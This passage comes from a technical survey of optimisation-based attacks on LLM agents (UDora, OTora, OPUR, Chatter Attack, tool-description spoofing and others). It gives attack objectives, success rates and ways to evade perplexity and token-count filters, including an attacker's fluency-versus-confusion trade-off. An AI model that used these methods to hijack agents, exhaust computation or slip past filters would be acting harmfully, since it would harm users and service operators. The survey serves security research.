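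False examples of how the agent should respond had no effect in either the instruction or the agent's memory. AgentPoison had succeeded with false examples in memory, but its optimised trigger made the agent retrieve them.

The orders were also hard for a model to recognise as attacks. When the agent's core model was asked whether a text could be harmful or violate policy, it flagged 90% of InjecAgent's instructions to cause direct harm and all of those to steal data, but none of the orders to loop or act irrelevantly. When it was asked about deliberate malfunction, it flagged 20% of complete prompts containing the loop order and 30% of those containing the GCG string. The paper's main text gives no perplexities. The loop order is fluent English and would probably pass a perplexity filter, although a person would find it odd in an email. Later attackers caused loops with ordinary prose that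 contained no orders.

### UDora

A GCG string optimised against another model shows little about what optimisation against the agent itself can do. By February 2026, 14 of the 37 attack papers surveyed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) used some form of optimisation, and six of those used gradients.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2025) argue in *UDora* that GCG's target, a fixed opening that agrees to the request, suits agents badly. An agent that reasons before acting rarely begins that way, and its style varies with the model and the prompt. *UDora* starts from the reasoning the agent writes and looks for places where the name of the tool the attacker wants called would almost fit.

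Suppose the attacker in the dentist example wants the agent to call the booking tool. The attacker puts a 25-token string in a review and records the agent's whole response z, including the probabilities of the alternatives at each token. The agent uses greedy decoding, meaning that it always takes the most probable token. The attacker then scores every position j in the response for the tool name t:

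rⱼ(t) = (mⱼ + p̄ⱼ) / (|t| + 1)

Here |t| is the number of tokens in the attacker's tool name, and mⱼ is how many of them, counting from the first, the response already contains at position j. p̄ⱼ is the mean probability of those matching tokens and the next one, which does not match. Suppose the name has four tokens and the agent wrote the first two while naming a similar tool, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the third token had a probability of 0.1 there, p̄ⱼ is 0.6 and the score is (2 + 0.6)/5 = 0.52. At a position where no tokens match and the first had a probability of 0.05, the score is 0.05/5 = 0.01.

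The score stops at the first mismatch because every later recorded probability depends on the token the agent wrote instead. This lets the attacker score all the positions from a single response. Computing the exact probability of the full name would require running the model again for each position.

The attacker next picks the set of non-overlapping positions with the highest total score and overwrites the text there with the tool name, which gives an altered response z*. In sequential mode, the attacker keeps existing occurrences of the name and adds one more. In joint mode, the attacker overwrites all the chosen positions at once.

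The string s in the review then has to make those insertions likely. With x as the user's instruction and o as the observation, the attacker maximises

Σᵢ p(t | x, o, s, z*[:jᵢ]),

where z*[:jᵢ] is the altered response up to the i-th chosen position. As in GCG, gradients suggest which tokens to swap, but the position score decides which swap to keep. In joint mode, a position counts only if the name fully matches at all the earlier ones. Without this rule, the inserted copies could make further copies look likely, although the real agent had never written the first. The agent then reasons afresh with the new string, and the attacker repeats the whole procedure until the agent calls the tool.

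In one example, a user asked whether a colleague was free at a certain time, and the calendar entry contained a request to make a cryptocurrency deposit. Before the string was optimised, the agent noted that the request seemed unrelated and decided to ignore it. Afterwards, it reasoned that it could use the deposit tool to check whether the event was a deposit request, and called the tool. In a shopping example, the agent wrote that laundry bags priced at $22,050.21 cost $15.99, and chose them. In both cases, the agent seems to have built a justification around a name that the string had made likely.

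The team tested two small open models on three benchmarks. For InjecAgent, they chose 100 cases in which the injected instruction had failed on its own, and added the string after it. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, they used 60 cases and put the string in the title of a product with the wrong price, attributes or category. The attack counted as a success if the agent clicked on that product. The 176 cases from AgentHarm are jailbreaks, because the user makes the harmful request and adds the string. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

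| Benchmark and model | Overt order or jailbreak template | GCG | UDora, sequential | UDora, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 77% | 93% | 81% |
| InjecAgent, Ministral-8B | 2% | 50% | 55% | 72% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 15.0% | 56.8% | 33.3% |
| WebShop, Ministral-8B | 28.3% | 51.8% | 81.8% | 46.8% |
| AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.7% | 60.8% | 86.9% | 89.2% |
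| AgentHarm, Ministral-8B | 66.5% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 100% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, such as 97% to 99% on InjecAgent, but they count a case as a success if any combination of mode and number of positions worked. This gives UDora several attempts to GCG's one. The figures in the table also take the best result from one to four positions. With a single position in sequential mode, UDora still reached 92% on InjecAgent with Llama, compared with 77% for GCG. The fixed opening was a much bigger handicap on WebShop, where the team thinks the agent needs longer reasoning to reach its final action.

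The last row of the table fits the team's explanation. On AgentHarm, Ministral tends to call the tool straight away, even when told to reason first, and GCG did as well as UDora. But the model also complied in 81.8% of those cases with no attack, so the two attacks had little room to differ.

UDora is a white-box attack in these tests, but it can also work with only token probabilities. UDora attacked an email assistant based on GPT-4o using the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which the service returned. It made random replacements in the string and kept those that raised the score. The resulting email got the assistant to disclose the contents of recent emails, despite instructions to protect the user's privacy. The paper reports only one such demonstration and gives no success rate, and the method does not work if a service returns only text.

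UDora's objective does not favour readable text, and its strings are jumbles of word fragments and code. The paper's results include no perplexities or tests against filters. Jain and colleagues' filter would probably reject a run of 25 such tokens, because the run fills at least one of the filter's 10-token windows. The older target, an affirmative reply, remained in use after UDora. In June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used GCG with this target, and an LLM turned the attacker's goal into a sentence announcing the action.

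### OTora

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adapts UDora to disruption. The attack makes the agent reason for far longer than it needs to, but still lets it finish the user's task correctly. They call this reasoning-level denial of service. The attacker wants the agent to act correctly because a wrong action might trigger a safeguard that ends the run early, which would limit the wasted computation.

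The first stage optimises a short trigger string that makes the agent open a web page the attacker controls, and the second optimises the text on that page. Li and colleagues separate the stages because agents often truncate or summarise long, cluttered pages such as shop listings. A short trigger is likely to survive this, but a long passage may not. Attackers can keep the rest of their own page brief so that the agent reads the whole passage.

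The first stage adds a term to UDora's position score:

rⱼ(t) = (α·Mⱼ + β·Pⱼ + λ·Aⱼ) / (|t| + 1)

Mⱼ and Pⱼ are UDora's count of matching tokens and their mean probability. Aⱼ is the average attention to the attacker's string while the model writes the matching tokens. If the response already contains part of the target for a reason unrelated to the string, this attention should be low, and changing the string may not help much at that position. Setting λ to 0 and the other weights to 1 reduces the score to UDora's. OTora also compares five phrasings of the intention to open the page and optimises towards the one that best fits the agent's current reasoning.

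In the second stage, the page gives the agent a very demanding problem along with standing instructions about how to reason. These instructions stay in the agent's context, so they can lengthen its later steps too. An LLM writes variants of the page, and the attacker runs the whole agent on each one and scores it as

Score = S_RTI + S_FID + S_STAB.

S_RTI is the average inflation in reasoning tokens per step after the agent reads the page. S_FID measures whether the final result is still correct, and S_STAB is the negative of the variance in inflation across random seeds. In an ablation on the WebShop agent, the page took effect in only 52% of runs when it was selected for inflation alone, compared with 92% when it was selected using the full score. Inflation was also slightly lower.

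The table shows the second stage on WebShop, once the trigger has worked.

| Model | Time per task, without → with attack | Reasoning tokens | Page takes effect | Task accuracy, without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s → 170 s | 5.1 times as many | 82% | 92% → 94% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 30 s → 325 s | 9.7 times | 92% | 95% → 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s → 310 s | 9.1 times | 90% | 96% → 96% |

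The accuracy figures come from only 50 tasks per setting, and their 95% confidence intervals are often more than 10 points wide. They rule out a collapse in accuracy but not a drop of a few points.

The trigger's advantage over UDora is harder to establish. On WebShop with LLaMA-3.1-70B, OTora's trigger got the agent to open the page in 95% of cases, compared with 94% for UDora's and 85% for GCG's. The one-point difference between OTora and UDora is less than one task out of 50. The paper's ablations also give success rates of 74%, 82% and 90% for OTora on the same agent and model. OTora did need fewer optimisation steps than UDora in the main comparison, an average of 50 compared with 75.

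The white-box version uses the model's gradients and attention. The black-box version uses the token probabilities that the service returns, or a substitute model if it returns none. The black-box trigger, placed in an observation, worked in 42% to 58% of cases against GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Flash.

By default the attacker optimises both stages for a single task. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the search used about 7 million tokens for a WebShop trigger and about 20 million more for the page. Slowing down one purchase does not justify that much computation, so a practical attack would have to reuse its strings. When Li and colleagues reused a trigger on other WebShop tasks, the success rate of the whole attack fell from 48% to 19% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 87% to 31% on LLaMA-3.1-70B.

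Li and colleagues describe the injected content as benign-looking, but they measured no perplexities. The trigger's objective contains no fluency term, so the white-box triggers are probably as unreadable as UDora's. By contrast, an LLM writes the text on the attacker's page to suit the task. The team tested how well this text blends in by having a filter discard fetched content that seemed irrelevant. At one strict setting, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 48%, but accuracy on honest tasks also fell, from 95% to 64%. These are relative drops of 45% and 33%, which suggests that the filter barely distinguished the page from useful content.

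Counting tokens had similar problems. The team stopped any run in which a single step used more reasoning tokens than the honest average plus 1.5 standard deviations. The attack still succeeded in 58% of cases, and the rule stopped 28% of honest tasks. The attacks that escaped used 9.2 times the normal amount of reasoning, but spread it over enough steps that no single step exceeded the limit.

### Optimising over several runs

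UDora optimises against the single response that greedy decoding produces, but many agents sample their tokens at random and may rarely produce that response. If an agent picks the greedy token with probability 0.97 at each step, it will write the whole of a 100-token greedy response in only about 5% of runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A position that looks promising in that response may not exist in the others.

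Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, therefore start from everything the agent might write. Let ψ(y) ≥ 0 measure how harmful a response y is. The attacker wants a string s that maximises the expected harm

J(s) = E[ψ(Y)], with Y drawn from p(· | x, s).

If ψ is 1 when the agent takes the attacker's action and 0 otherwise, J is the ASR over repeated runs. The gradient of J is E[ψ(Y) ∇ log p(Y | x, s)], which the attacker could estimate by sampling responses. But at the start nearly every sampled response is harmless, so ψ is almost always 0 and the estimate gives the optimiser no direction.

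Dividing the gradient by J gives a more useful form. Define a new distribution over responses,

π(y | x, s) = p(y | x, s)·ψ(y) / J(s),

which favours responses that are both harmful and likely for this agent. Then

∇ log J(s) = ∇J(s) / J(s) = E[∇ log p(Y | x, s)], with Y now drawn from π.

So the best direction for raising expected harm at any given string is the one that makes responses drawn from π more likely. For example, suppose the dentist agent answers the user with probability 0.98. With probability 0.018 it reasons its way to a booking, and with probability 0.002 it opens with a stock phrase of agreement and then books. Under π, the two harmful responses have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but GCG optimises only for the stock phrase, which has the weight of 0.1.

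The attacker cannot draw many samples from π while harmful responses are rare, so Xu and colleagues build substitutes with a method called OPUR. At each step, they sample up to three responses from the agent and score the positions in each with UDora's formula. UDora takes the highest-scoring set of positions, but OPUR chooses positions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(rⱼ/τ), where a higher τ spreads the choice more widely. It tries four sets of positions per response and keeps the two whose insertions are easiest to make likely. It averages the gradients over everything it has kept and chooses the new string that does best on average. The search stops early only when every sampled response takes the attacker's action. The substitutes are not true draws from π, so the identity motivates the method but does not guarantee that each step raises J.

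The team reran UDora with random sampling, using the same two small models as the original paper. The table compares attack success rates when both methods use the same number of responses per step. For UDora, it shows the result from whichever mode did better.

| Benchmark and model | UDora, one response | OPUR, one response | UDora, three responses | OPUR, three responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
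| InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 46% | 39% | 49% |
| InjecAgent, Ministral-8B | 28% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 5% | 18% | 27% |
| WebShop, Ministral-8B | 8% | 12% | 28% | 37% |
| AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 57% | 62% | 75% |

On WebShop, both methods did far better with three responses than with one, which supports the claim that a single response misleads the optimiser. Choosing positions at random seems to help too, but how much it contributes is less certain. With three responses, OPUR led by five cases out of 60 on WebShop for each model. On InjecAgent, REINFORCE-GCG, which keeps GCG's search but rewards sampled responses for their meaning, reached 47% and 38%, within two cases in 100 of OPUR. Using three responses also takes more computation at each step.

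Random sampling may also explain much of the gap between these figures and UDora's original ones. On InjecAgent with Llama, sequential UDora fell from 93% in its own paper to 44% here, and GCG fell from 77% to 30%. But the set-ups also differ in other ways. For instance, the original tests started from strings already optimised on another example, and reported results for the number of positions that worked best.

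OPUR needs white-box access, and its paper reports no perplexities. It builds its strings with the same kind of token swaps as UDora, and neither method rewards fluency. In one example, the string is in the title of a coffee product, and the agent clicks on the product while stating that it is not the audio cable the user wanted. The π term favours responses that the agent would be likely to write, but it does not constrain how unnatural the string in the observation can be.

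## 2025–2026: Raising uncertainty while keeping the text fluent

UDora and OPUR both target an action the attacker has chosen, such as a call to the booking tool. An attacker who only wants disruption may prefer text that leaves the agent unsure what to do. An optimiser can search for such text by raising the entropy of the model's output. The attacker can compute this entropy from the model's probabilities, and follow its gradient in a white-box setting, without writing a target response. Several teams have used entropy this way since 2025, but mostly against chatbots and models that process images, and not always to disrupt them.

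### Entropy over the text the model reads

LLMs sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, and asking a model to repeat one word forever occasionally triggers this. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 (70B) 500 such prompts. The model stopped repeating the word in 78% of cases and then mostly wrote meaningless text. Before it reproduced training data, its token entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens.

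The team therefore built the Confusion-Inducing Attack (CIA), which tries to cause that rise directly. It searches for a snippet of L tokens, s₁ to s_L, that maximises

(1/L) · Σₜ₌₁ᴸ H(p(· | s₁…sₜ₋₁)).

The sum runs over the snippet's own positions, so it measures the model's uncertainty about each next token as it processes the snippet. The search procedure is GCG's, but it uses this average instead of the loss on a target opening. When Ko and colleagues maximised the entropy only at the end of the snippet, they extracted less data.

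With CIA snippets, 22.2% of the responses from Llama 2 (70B) contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appear in open pretraining datasets. The rate was 0.2% with the repetition prompts and 10.8%, almost half of CIA's rate, with 20 random tokens and no optimisation. Optimisation mattered proportionally more on the smaller OLMo (7B), where the rates were 6.0% for CIA and 1.2% for random tokens.

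Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, was much harder to confuse. CIA and random tokens both extracted data in 1.2% of responses. After Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions paired with irrelevant answers, the rate rose to 3.0% for CIA and 2.4% for random tokens, a difference of three responses in 500. An attacker who controls only an observation cannot do this fine-tuning.

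CIA's objective has no fluency term, but a text can in principle be fluent and still have high entropy. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, so text sampled from the model has a mean surprisal close to its mean entropy. An attacker can lower the surprisal by choosing likelier tokens than sampling would. Suppose that at some position the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 31,999 tokens in its vocabulary. The entropy is 5.9 nats, but the likely token has a surprisal of only 0.69 nats. An attacker who could string together enough positions like this one would have a fluent text with high entropy.

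### Entropy of the next token

Images make the search easier, because an attacker can change a pixel by any small amount. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, altered a screenshot of a web page so that multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, would be unsure how to begin describing it. They looked for a change δ to the image x that solves

maximise (1/M) · Σⱼ₌₁ᴹ H(pⱼ(· | x + δ, t)), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

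Here t is the question text, M is the number of models under attack, and pⱼ is model j's distribution over its 50 most likely first tokens. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The limit ε restricts changes to the image, much as a perplexity cap restricts text. The experiments use ε = 0.01, where people cannot see the change, and ε = 1, where the attacker may replace the image entirely.

The pair measured success as a multiple of a baseline, which was the higher of the model's entropy on the clean screenshot and its entropy on one with random noise. They tried three step sizes for the optimiser.

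| Limit on the change | Best result on the models under attack | Best result on unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| None in effect (ε = 1) | 5.08 times baseline | 1.65 times |
| Invisible (ε = 0.01) | 2.30 times | 1.13 times |

The two results for unrestricted changes come from different step sizes, so no single image is known to achieve both. The step size that gave 5.08 on the models under attack gave only 1.14 on unseen models, and the one that gave 1.65 on unseen models gave 3.27 on the models under attack. The attacker apparently has to choose between confusing the models under attack badly and confusing unseen models a little. Requiring the changes to be invisible removed more than half of the effect on the models under attack and nearly all of it on unseen models.

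Closed models followed the same pattern. Unrestricted images led GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro to describe things that were not there, though Gemini 3.0 recognised one as noise. None of the invisible versions worked, and the models described the original web page accurately.

The highest entropy values usually accompanied a collapse into repetition, while confident descriptions of nonexistent objects accompanied smaller rises. Entropy can be high at the first token even when the text that follows reads as confident.

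Hoscilowicz and Janicki suggest that site owners could use the attack to keep AI agents out. Owners wouldn't need to hide it, and a visible patch covering about 9% of the screenshot raised entropy to 3.05 times the baseline in the white-box setting. However, the experiments only test how models describe a single image, and Hoscilowicz and Janicki list tests on multi-step agents as future work. An agent that misreads one screenshot might scroll, reload or read the page's text instead.

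An attacker can also raise entropy to get a particular kind of answer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used it for jailbreaks. A model that is going to refuse typically puts most of its probability on a few refusal openings. The team used GCG to find suffixes that flatten this distribution, minimising

L(q) = −H(p(y₁ | q, y₁ ∈ S)),

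where q is the whole prompt, y₁ is the first token of the answer, and S is a set of allowed tokens that leaves out control tokens such as the end marker. Some of the openings that gain probability lead to a harmful answer. The attacker leaves the later tokens alone, so the model goes on to write coherently.

This works best for an attacker who can sample many answers and keep the most harmful. If 3% of answers are harmful, a single attempt will probably fail, but 50 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The table shows results on 100 harmful requests and includes GCG's usual target, an opening that agrees to the request, for comparison.

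| Model and number of GCG steps | One answer, usual target | One answer, entropy | 50 answers, usual target | 50 answers, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 steps | 22% | 23% | 46% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 5 steps | 11% | 11% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 250 steps | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |

The entropy objective gets results quickly, but the usual target catches up or overtakes it with more optimisation. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution at every token, did not substitute for it. On Llama 3.1 8B, 50 samples with no suffix produced a harmful answer for 46% of requests, and 1,000 samples did so for only 65%. Beyer and colleagues also maximised entropy over more than the first token. This did not raise the success rate and sometimes made the answers incoherent, which would be a failure for a jailbreak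 but might suit an attacker who wanted disruption.

The result is also relevant to agents, although the team did not test any. If an injection made an agent equally likely to choose any of eight actions, one of which was a harmful booking, the agent would make that booking in about one run in eight. An attack meant only to raise uncertainty can therefore hijack some runs by chance.

### Entropy over a long answer

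Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, used entropy to make reasoning models write far more than they need to. The attacker places a 20-token string in front of the user's question and minimises

L = α·L_ID + β·L_IA + λ·L_GE.

L_ID is GCG's loss with a different target, a short opening that expresses doubt or a complication instead of agreement. L_IA falls as the model pays more attention to that opening later on, at words such as "wait" and "however" and the tokens just after them. L_GE is the negative of the token entropy, summed over K tokens of the answer:

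L_GE = −Σₖ₌₁ᴷ H(p(· | a, x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)),

where a is the attacker's string, x is the question and y is the answer. CIA measures entropy over what the model reads, and this attack measures it over what the model writes.

The team's mathematical argument for the entropy term starts from the way answers end. A model stops when it picks a special end token. Let h be that token's probability at some step, and let Δ be its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) minus the average logit, weighted by probability. Then

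ln h = Δ − H.

At a fixed Δ, each extra nat of entropy divides the chance of stopping by e. For example, if Δ is −3, raising H from 1 to 2 nats reduces the chance of stopping from 1.8% to 0.7% per token. If those values persisted, the model would write another 148 tokens on average instead of 55. But Δ can change. If the model had almost ruled out the end token, flattening the distribution would make that token more likely. To prove a lower bound on the expected length, Miao and colleagues have to assume that the chance of stopping stays below a certain level throughout.

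On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote 424 tokens per answer. Under attack it wrote 13,346, or 31.5 times as many. When the attack optimised only for the opening, the model still wrote 8,088, so the opening accounts for most of the effect. The contribution of entropy is less clear, because the team's tests of the weight λ show an odd pattern. The other two weights stay at their defaults in this table.

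| Weight on entropy (λ) | Mean answer length in tokens, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,282 ± 1,401 |
| 0.5 | 8,517 ± 1,437 |
| 0.75 | 9,106 ± 1,431 |
| 1 (default) | 13,346 ± 1,067 |
| 1.25 | 9,967 ± 1,515 |
| 1.5 | 8,681 ± 1,396 |

The answers were about as long as with no entropy term at every weight except the default. If entropy lengthened answers, weights of 0.75 and 1.25 should show some of the gain. A lucky search, or tuning on the same problems, could explain much of the increase at the default weight.

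The results on sampling temperature also fit poorly with the idea that uncertainty keeps a model writing. A higher temperature makes the sampled tokens more random, but raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 shortened the answers under attack from 14,984 tokens to 8,356. Miao and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness sometimes lets the model escape its self-doubt.

The attack wastes computation and also disrupts the task. On the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many answers hit the 16,384-token limit before reaching a result. OTora's attacker, by contrast, wanted the agent to finish correctly.

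For models whose gradients the attacker cannot see, the team replaced GCG with Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the loss of an untried string from its similarity to strings already tried. It chooses the next string to try by balancing a good predicted loss against the chance of learning something new. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output from 240 tokens to 2,860 on GSM8K, and from 5,980 to 15,316 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which the model carries out tasks at a command line. The Terminal-Bench result is the closest any of these entropy attacks has come to a test on an agent's observations, but the string was in the prompt, not in text the agent read while working.

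Miao and colleagues considered the perplexity of the model's opening words but did not constrain that of the attacker's string. They looked for a low-perplexity opening because GCG can more easily find a string that makes the model produce it. The opening in their example has a perplexity of 82, compared with 331 for one about how much cats sleep. The published example of the attacker's string is a jumble of names, code and word fragments.

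Even so, a perplexity filter stopped only part of the attack. In a simulated service where a tenth of the requests were malicious, an average of 17.4 requests were in progress without the filter and 11.0 with it, compared with 2.2 when there was no attack. The ordinary question after the string may have lowered the perplexity score.

### Combining uncertainty with fluency

None of these objectives asks for text that is both confusing and fluent. An attacker who wanted both in an agent's observation could maximise

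J = H − λ·s,

where H is the agent's action entropy after it reads the injected text, and s is the mean surprisal per token of that text. The weight λ is the amount of action entropy the attacker would give up to lower the mean surprisal by 1 nat. This has the same shape as the loss in naturalistic GCG, with uncertainty in place of the target opening. The attacker could also set a cap, maximising H subject to s ≤ s_max.

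In an invented example, an agent has eight permitted actions, so H cannot exceed ln 8 = 2.08 nats. The attacker has three candidate texts. Text A is bland and hardly affects the agent, text B is slightly unusual and leaves the agent undecided between a couple of actions, and text C is a string of random tokens that makes the agent choose almost at random.

| Text | s | Perplexity (eˢ) | H | J at λ = 0.1 | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 2 |
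|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 12 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −1.15 | **−4.9** |
| B | 3.0 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | **−0.7** | −5.2 |
| C | 8.0 | 2,981 | 1.9 | **1.1** | −2.1 | −14.1 |

C scores highest when λ is below 0.22 (where 1.9 − 8λ > 0.8 − 3λ), A when λ is above 1.4 (where 0.1 − 2.5λ > 0.8 − 3λ), and B in between. The formula doesn't determine which λ an attacker should use. A value that is too low would produce gibberish, and one that is too high would produce harmless text.

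An attacker who knows or can guess the defender's filter can set a perplexity cap more easily. A cap of 50 corresponds to a mean surprisal of ln 50 = 3.91 nats. This excludes C, and the attacker chooses B over A because B has higher entropy. The attacker gains nothing by lowering the perplexity further once the text passes the filter.

All three texts are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other text beats them on one measure without losing on the other. The texts become more confusing and less fluent from A to B to C. A fourth text with s = 3.5 and H = 0.6 would not be on the front, because B is better on both measures.

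Trying several values of λ does not always reveal the whole front. A text D with s = 5.0 and H = 1.1 would belong on the front, since it is more confusing than B and more fluent than C. But D scores higher than B only when λ is below 0.15, and higher than C only when λ is above 0.27, so no value of λ selects it. On a plot of H against s, D lies below the straight line from B to C, and for any λ, one end of that line has a higher weighted sum than a point beneath it. A cap can select D. If the filter allowed perplexities up to 200, or 5.3 nats, D would be the attacker's best choice, while an attacker who tried every λ and kept the best text that passed would end up with B.

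When the agent reasons before it acts, H depends on whether it is measured after a single thought or over repeated runs. Suppose half of the thoughts the agent might write always lead it to answer the user, and the other half always lead it to fetch more reviews. The action entropy is then 0 after any one thought, but ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats over repeated runs from the same observation. An attacker who measured H after a single thought would conclude that the text had no effect. To estimate the entropy over repeated runs, the attacker has to sample many thoughts for every candidate text, which multiplies the computation the search requires.

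The objective also rewards text that makes the task impossible, for instance by contradicting every genuine review of the dentist. An agent that is then equally likely to choose any action may be responding reasonably rather than malfunctioning. The benchmark AgentNoiseBench therefore requires its disturbances to leave each task solvable.

### Measured trade-offs

No published attack seems to optimise an agent's observations for both action entropy and mean surprisal. The closest measurements come from work on prompts, tool descriptions and physical scenes. In each case the attacker wants something other than entropy, such as a long answer or the choice of a particular tool.

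*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a controlled test of how fluency affects an attack. It takes two existing attacks that provoke overthinking, RareTrap and ThinkTrap, and changes only how they produce text. Both attacks search over lists of random numbers. They convert each list into a prompt, send it to the target model, and use the length of the response to decide which numbers to try next. The original conversion multiplies the numbers by a random matrix and picks the nearest token at each position independently, so neighbouring tokens are unrelated. The new version feeds the numbers to a diffusion language model, which is trained to turn random noise into text in a series of steps.

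The new prompts are clumsy but recognisable English, with invented product names and unfinished sentences. RareTrap estimates how often a randomly generated prompt makes the model write at least 20,000 tokens, which allows a direct comparison. These are six of the ten models tested.

| Model | Random mapping | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 0.21% |
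| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |

Keeping the text fluent lowered the rate on five of the ten models, raised it on two and changed it by less than a factor of two on the other three. The rate fell by a factor of about 40 on Mistral-7B and rose by a factor of about 10 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exact factors are uncertain because the random-mapping figures come from a single published run for each model and the smallest estimates rest on few distinct prompts.

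The difference in perplexity is far larger. Al-Lawati and colleagues computed it per character, because a rare character can take up several tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict. Successful RareTrap prompts scored between 3 and 5 with the diffusion model, and between about 3,000 and 7 million with the random mapping. For ThinkTrap, whose original prompts contain more common word fragments, the scores fell from between 20 and 28 to between 4.3 and 5.4. ThinkTrap's longest responses were at least as long as with the original prompts on all three models tested, though part of this advantage was present before the search began.

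A filter can still catch many of these prompts. Real user prompts had a median score of 1.9. A filter that flagged about 1% of real prompts caught every successful prompt from the random mapping and 67.9% of those from the diffusion model, so about a third of the latter got through. When the filter was allowed to flag 5% of real prompts, it caught 94.2% of the diffusion model's successful prompts. On the more familiar per-token scale, the median perplexity of the successful prompts ranged from 95 to 286 across the six models for which the team reports it. The cap of 50 in the invented example would therefore block at least half of them on each of these models.

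One result is evidence against a trade-off, since among prompts from the same diffusion generator, the less predictable ones were not more effective. On four of those six models, the prompts that triggered long responses were more predictable than the ones the search had started from, with 0.46 to 0.67 times the perplexity after adjusting for length. On the other two models, the difference was small.

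The diffusion model wrote these prompts without any context, so although they are fluent, most would look out of place among reviews of a dentist.

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) studies text that has a context to fit. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets anyone publish a tool with a description of what it does. The attacker publishes an imitation of a genuine tool and wants the agent to choose the imitation. The attacker writes the imitation's description, d, to maximise the chance that the agent selects it across a range of user requests, subject to Δ(d, d_b) ≤ η, where Δ measures the difference in meaning between d and the genuine description d_b, and η is the limit on that difference.

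In practice, an LLM does the optimising by rewriting a pool of candidate descriptions. For each candidate, it receives the agent's choice of tool and the description's perplexity under GPT-2. It is instructed to prefer lower perplexity and to revise any description whose perplexity exceeds that of the genuine one. This caps perplexity at the genuine description's level only if the LLM follows the instructions.

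The resulting descriptions succeeded more often than overt ones and were harder to detect. On the team's own benchmark, with ten tools to choose from, Llama-3.3-70B picked the imitation in 88.7% of cases, compared with 75.2% for ToolHijacker, an earlier attack whose descriptions often contain orders to select the tool. An LLM asked to spot malicious descriptions flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's and none of the new ones. The team also asked people to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least (6). The genuine descriptions averaged 4.03, the new attack's 4.00 and ToolHijacker's 2.68.

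Keeping the text fluent probably weakens the attack so little here because the attacker wants the agent to pick one tool over others that do the same job. The agent picks by reading the tools' descriptions, so the attacker benefits from a clear description that suits the request, which a good tool would also have. An attacker who wants the agent to book a dentist's appointment the user didn't request cannot rely on this overlap.

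It is also unclear how much the perplexity scores contributed. Dai and colleagues note that LLMs are poor at interpreting raw numbers. A basic version that received only the agent's choice and the perplexity succeeded in 40% of cases. The full version adds examples of descriptions that worked and descriptions that failed, and a rule that calls for smaller changes once something has worked. Removing that rule lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points.

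The formula closest to J = H − λ·s comes from an attack on physical scenes. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, consider a robot or headset whose multimodal model describes its surroundings. The attacker places an object bearing text, such as a whiteboard or a poster, where the camera will see it. Their attack, PI3D, chooses the object's position and orientation Θ to maximise

J(Θ, φ) = Y(Θ, φ) − λ·V(Θ).

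Here φ is the text on the object, and Y is 1 if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. V is another multimodal model's score, from 0 to 1, of how physically implausible the placement looks, for example because the object floats or its shading is wrong. The plausibility weight λ is 0.3.

With these numbers, a placement that works always scores higher than one that fails. The least plausible placement that works scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the most plausible one that fails scores 0. Plausibility therefore only affects the ranking of placements with the same outcome, as it would for any λ below 1. It can outweigh a higher success rate when PI3D estimates Y instead of testing it. PI3D does this for placements similar to ones it has already tested, by averaging the results of those earlier tests. For example, a placement with an estimated success rate of 0.6 and an implausibility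 of 0.2 scores 0.54, while one with a success rate of 0.7 and an implausibility of 0.6 scores 0.52.

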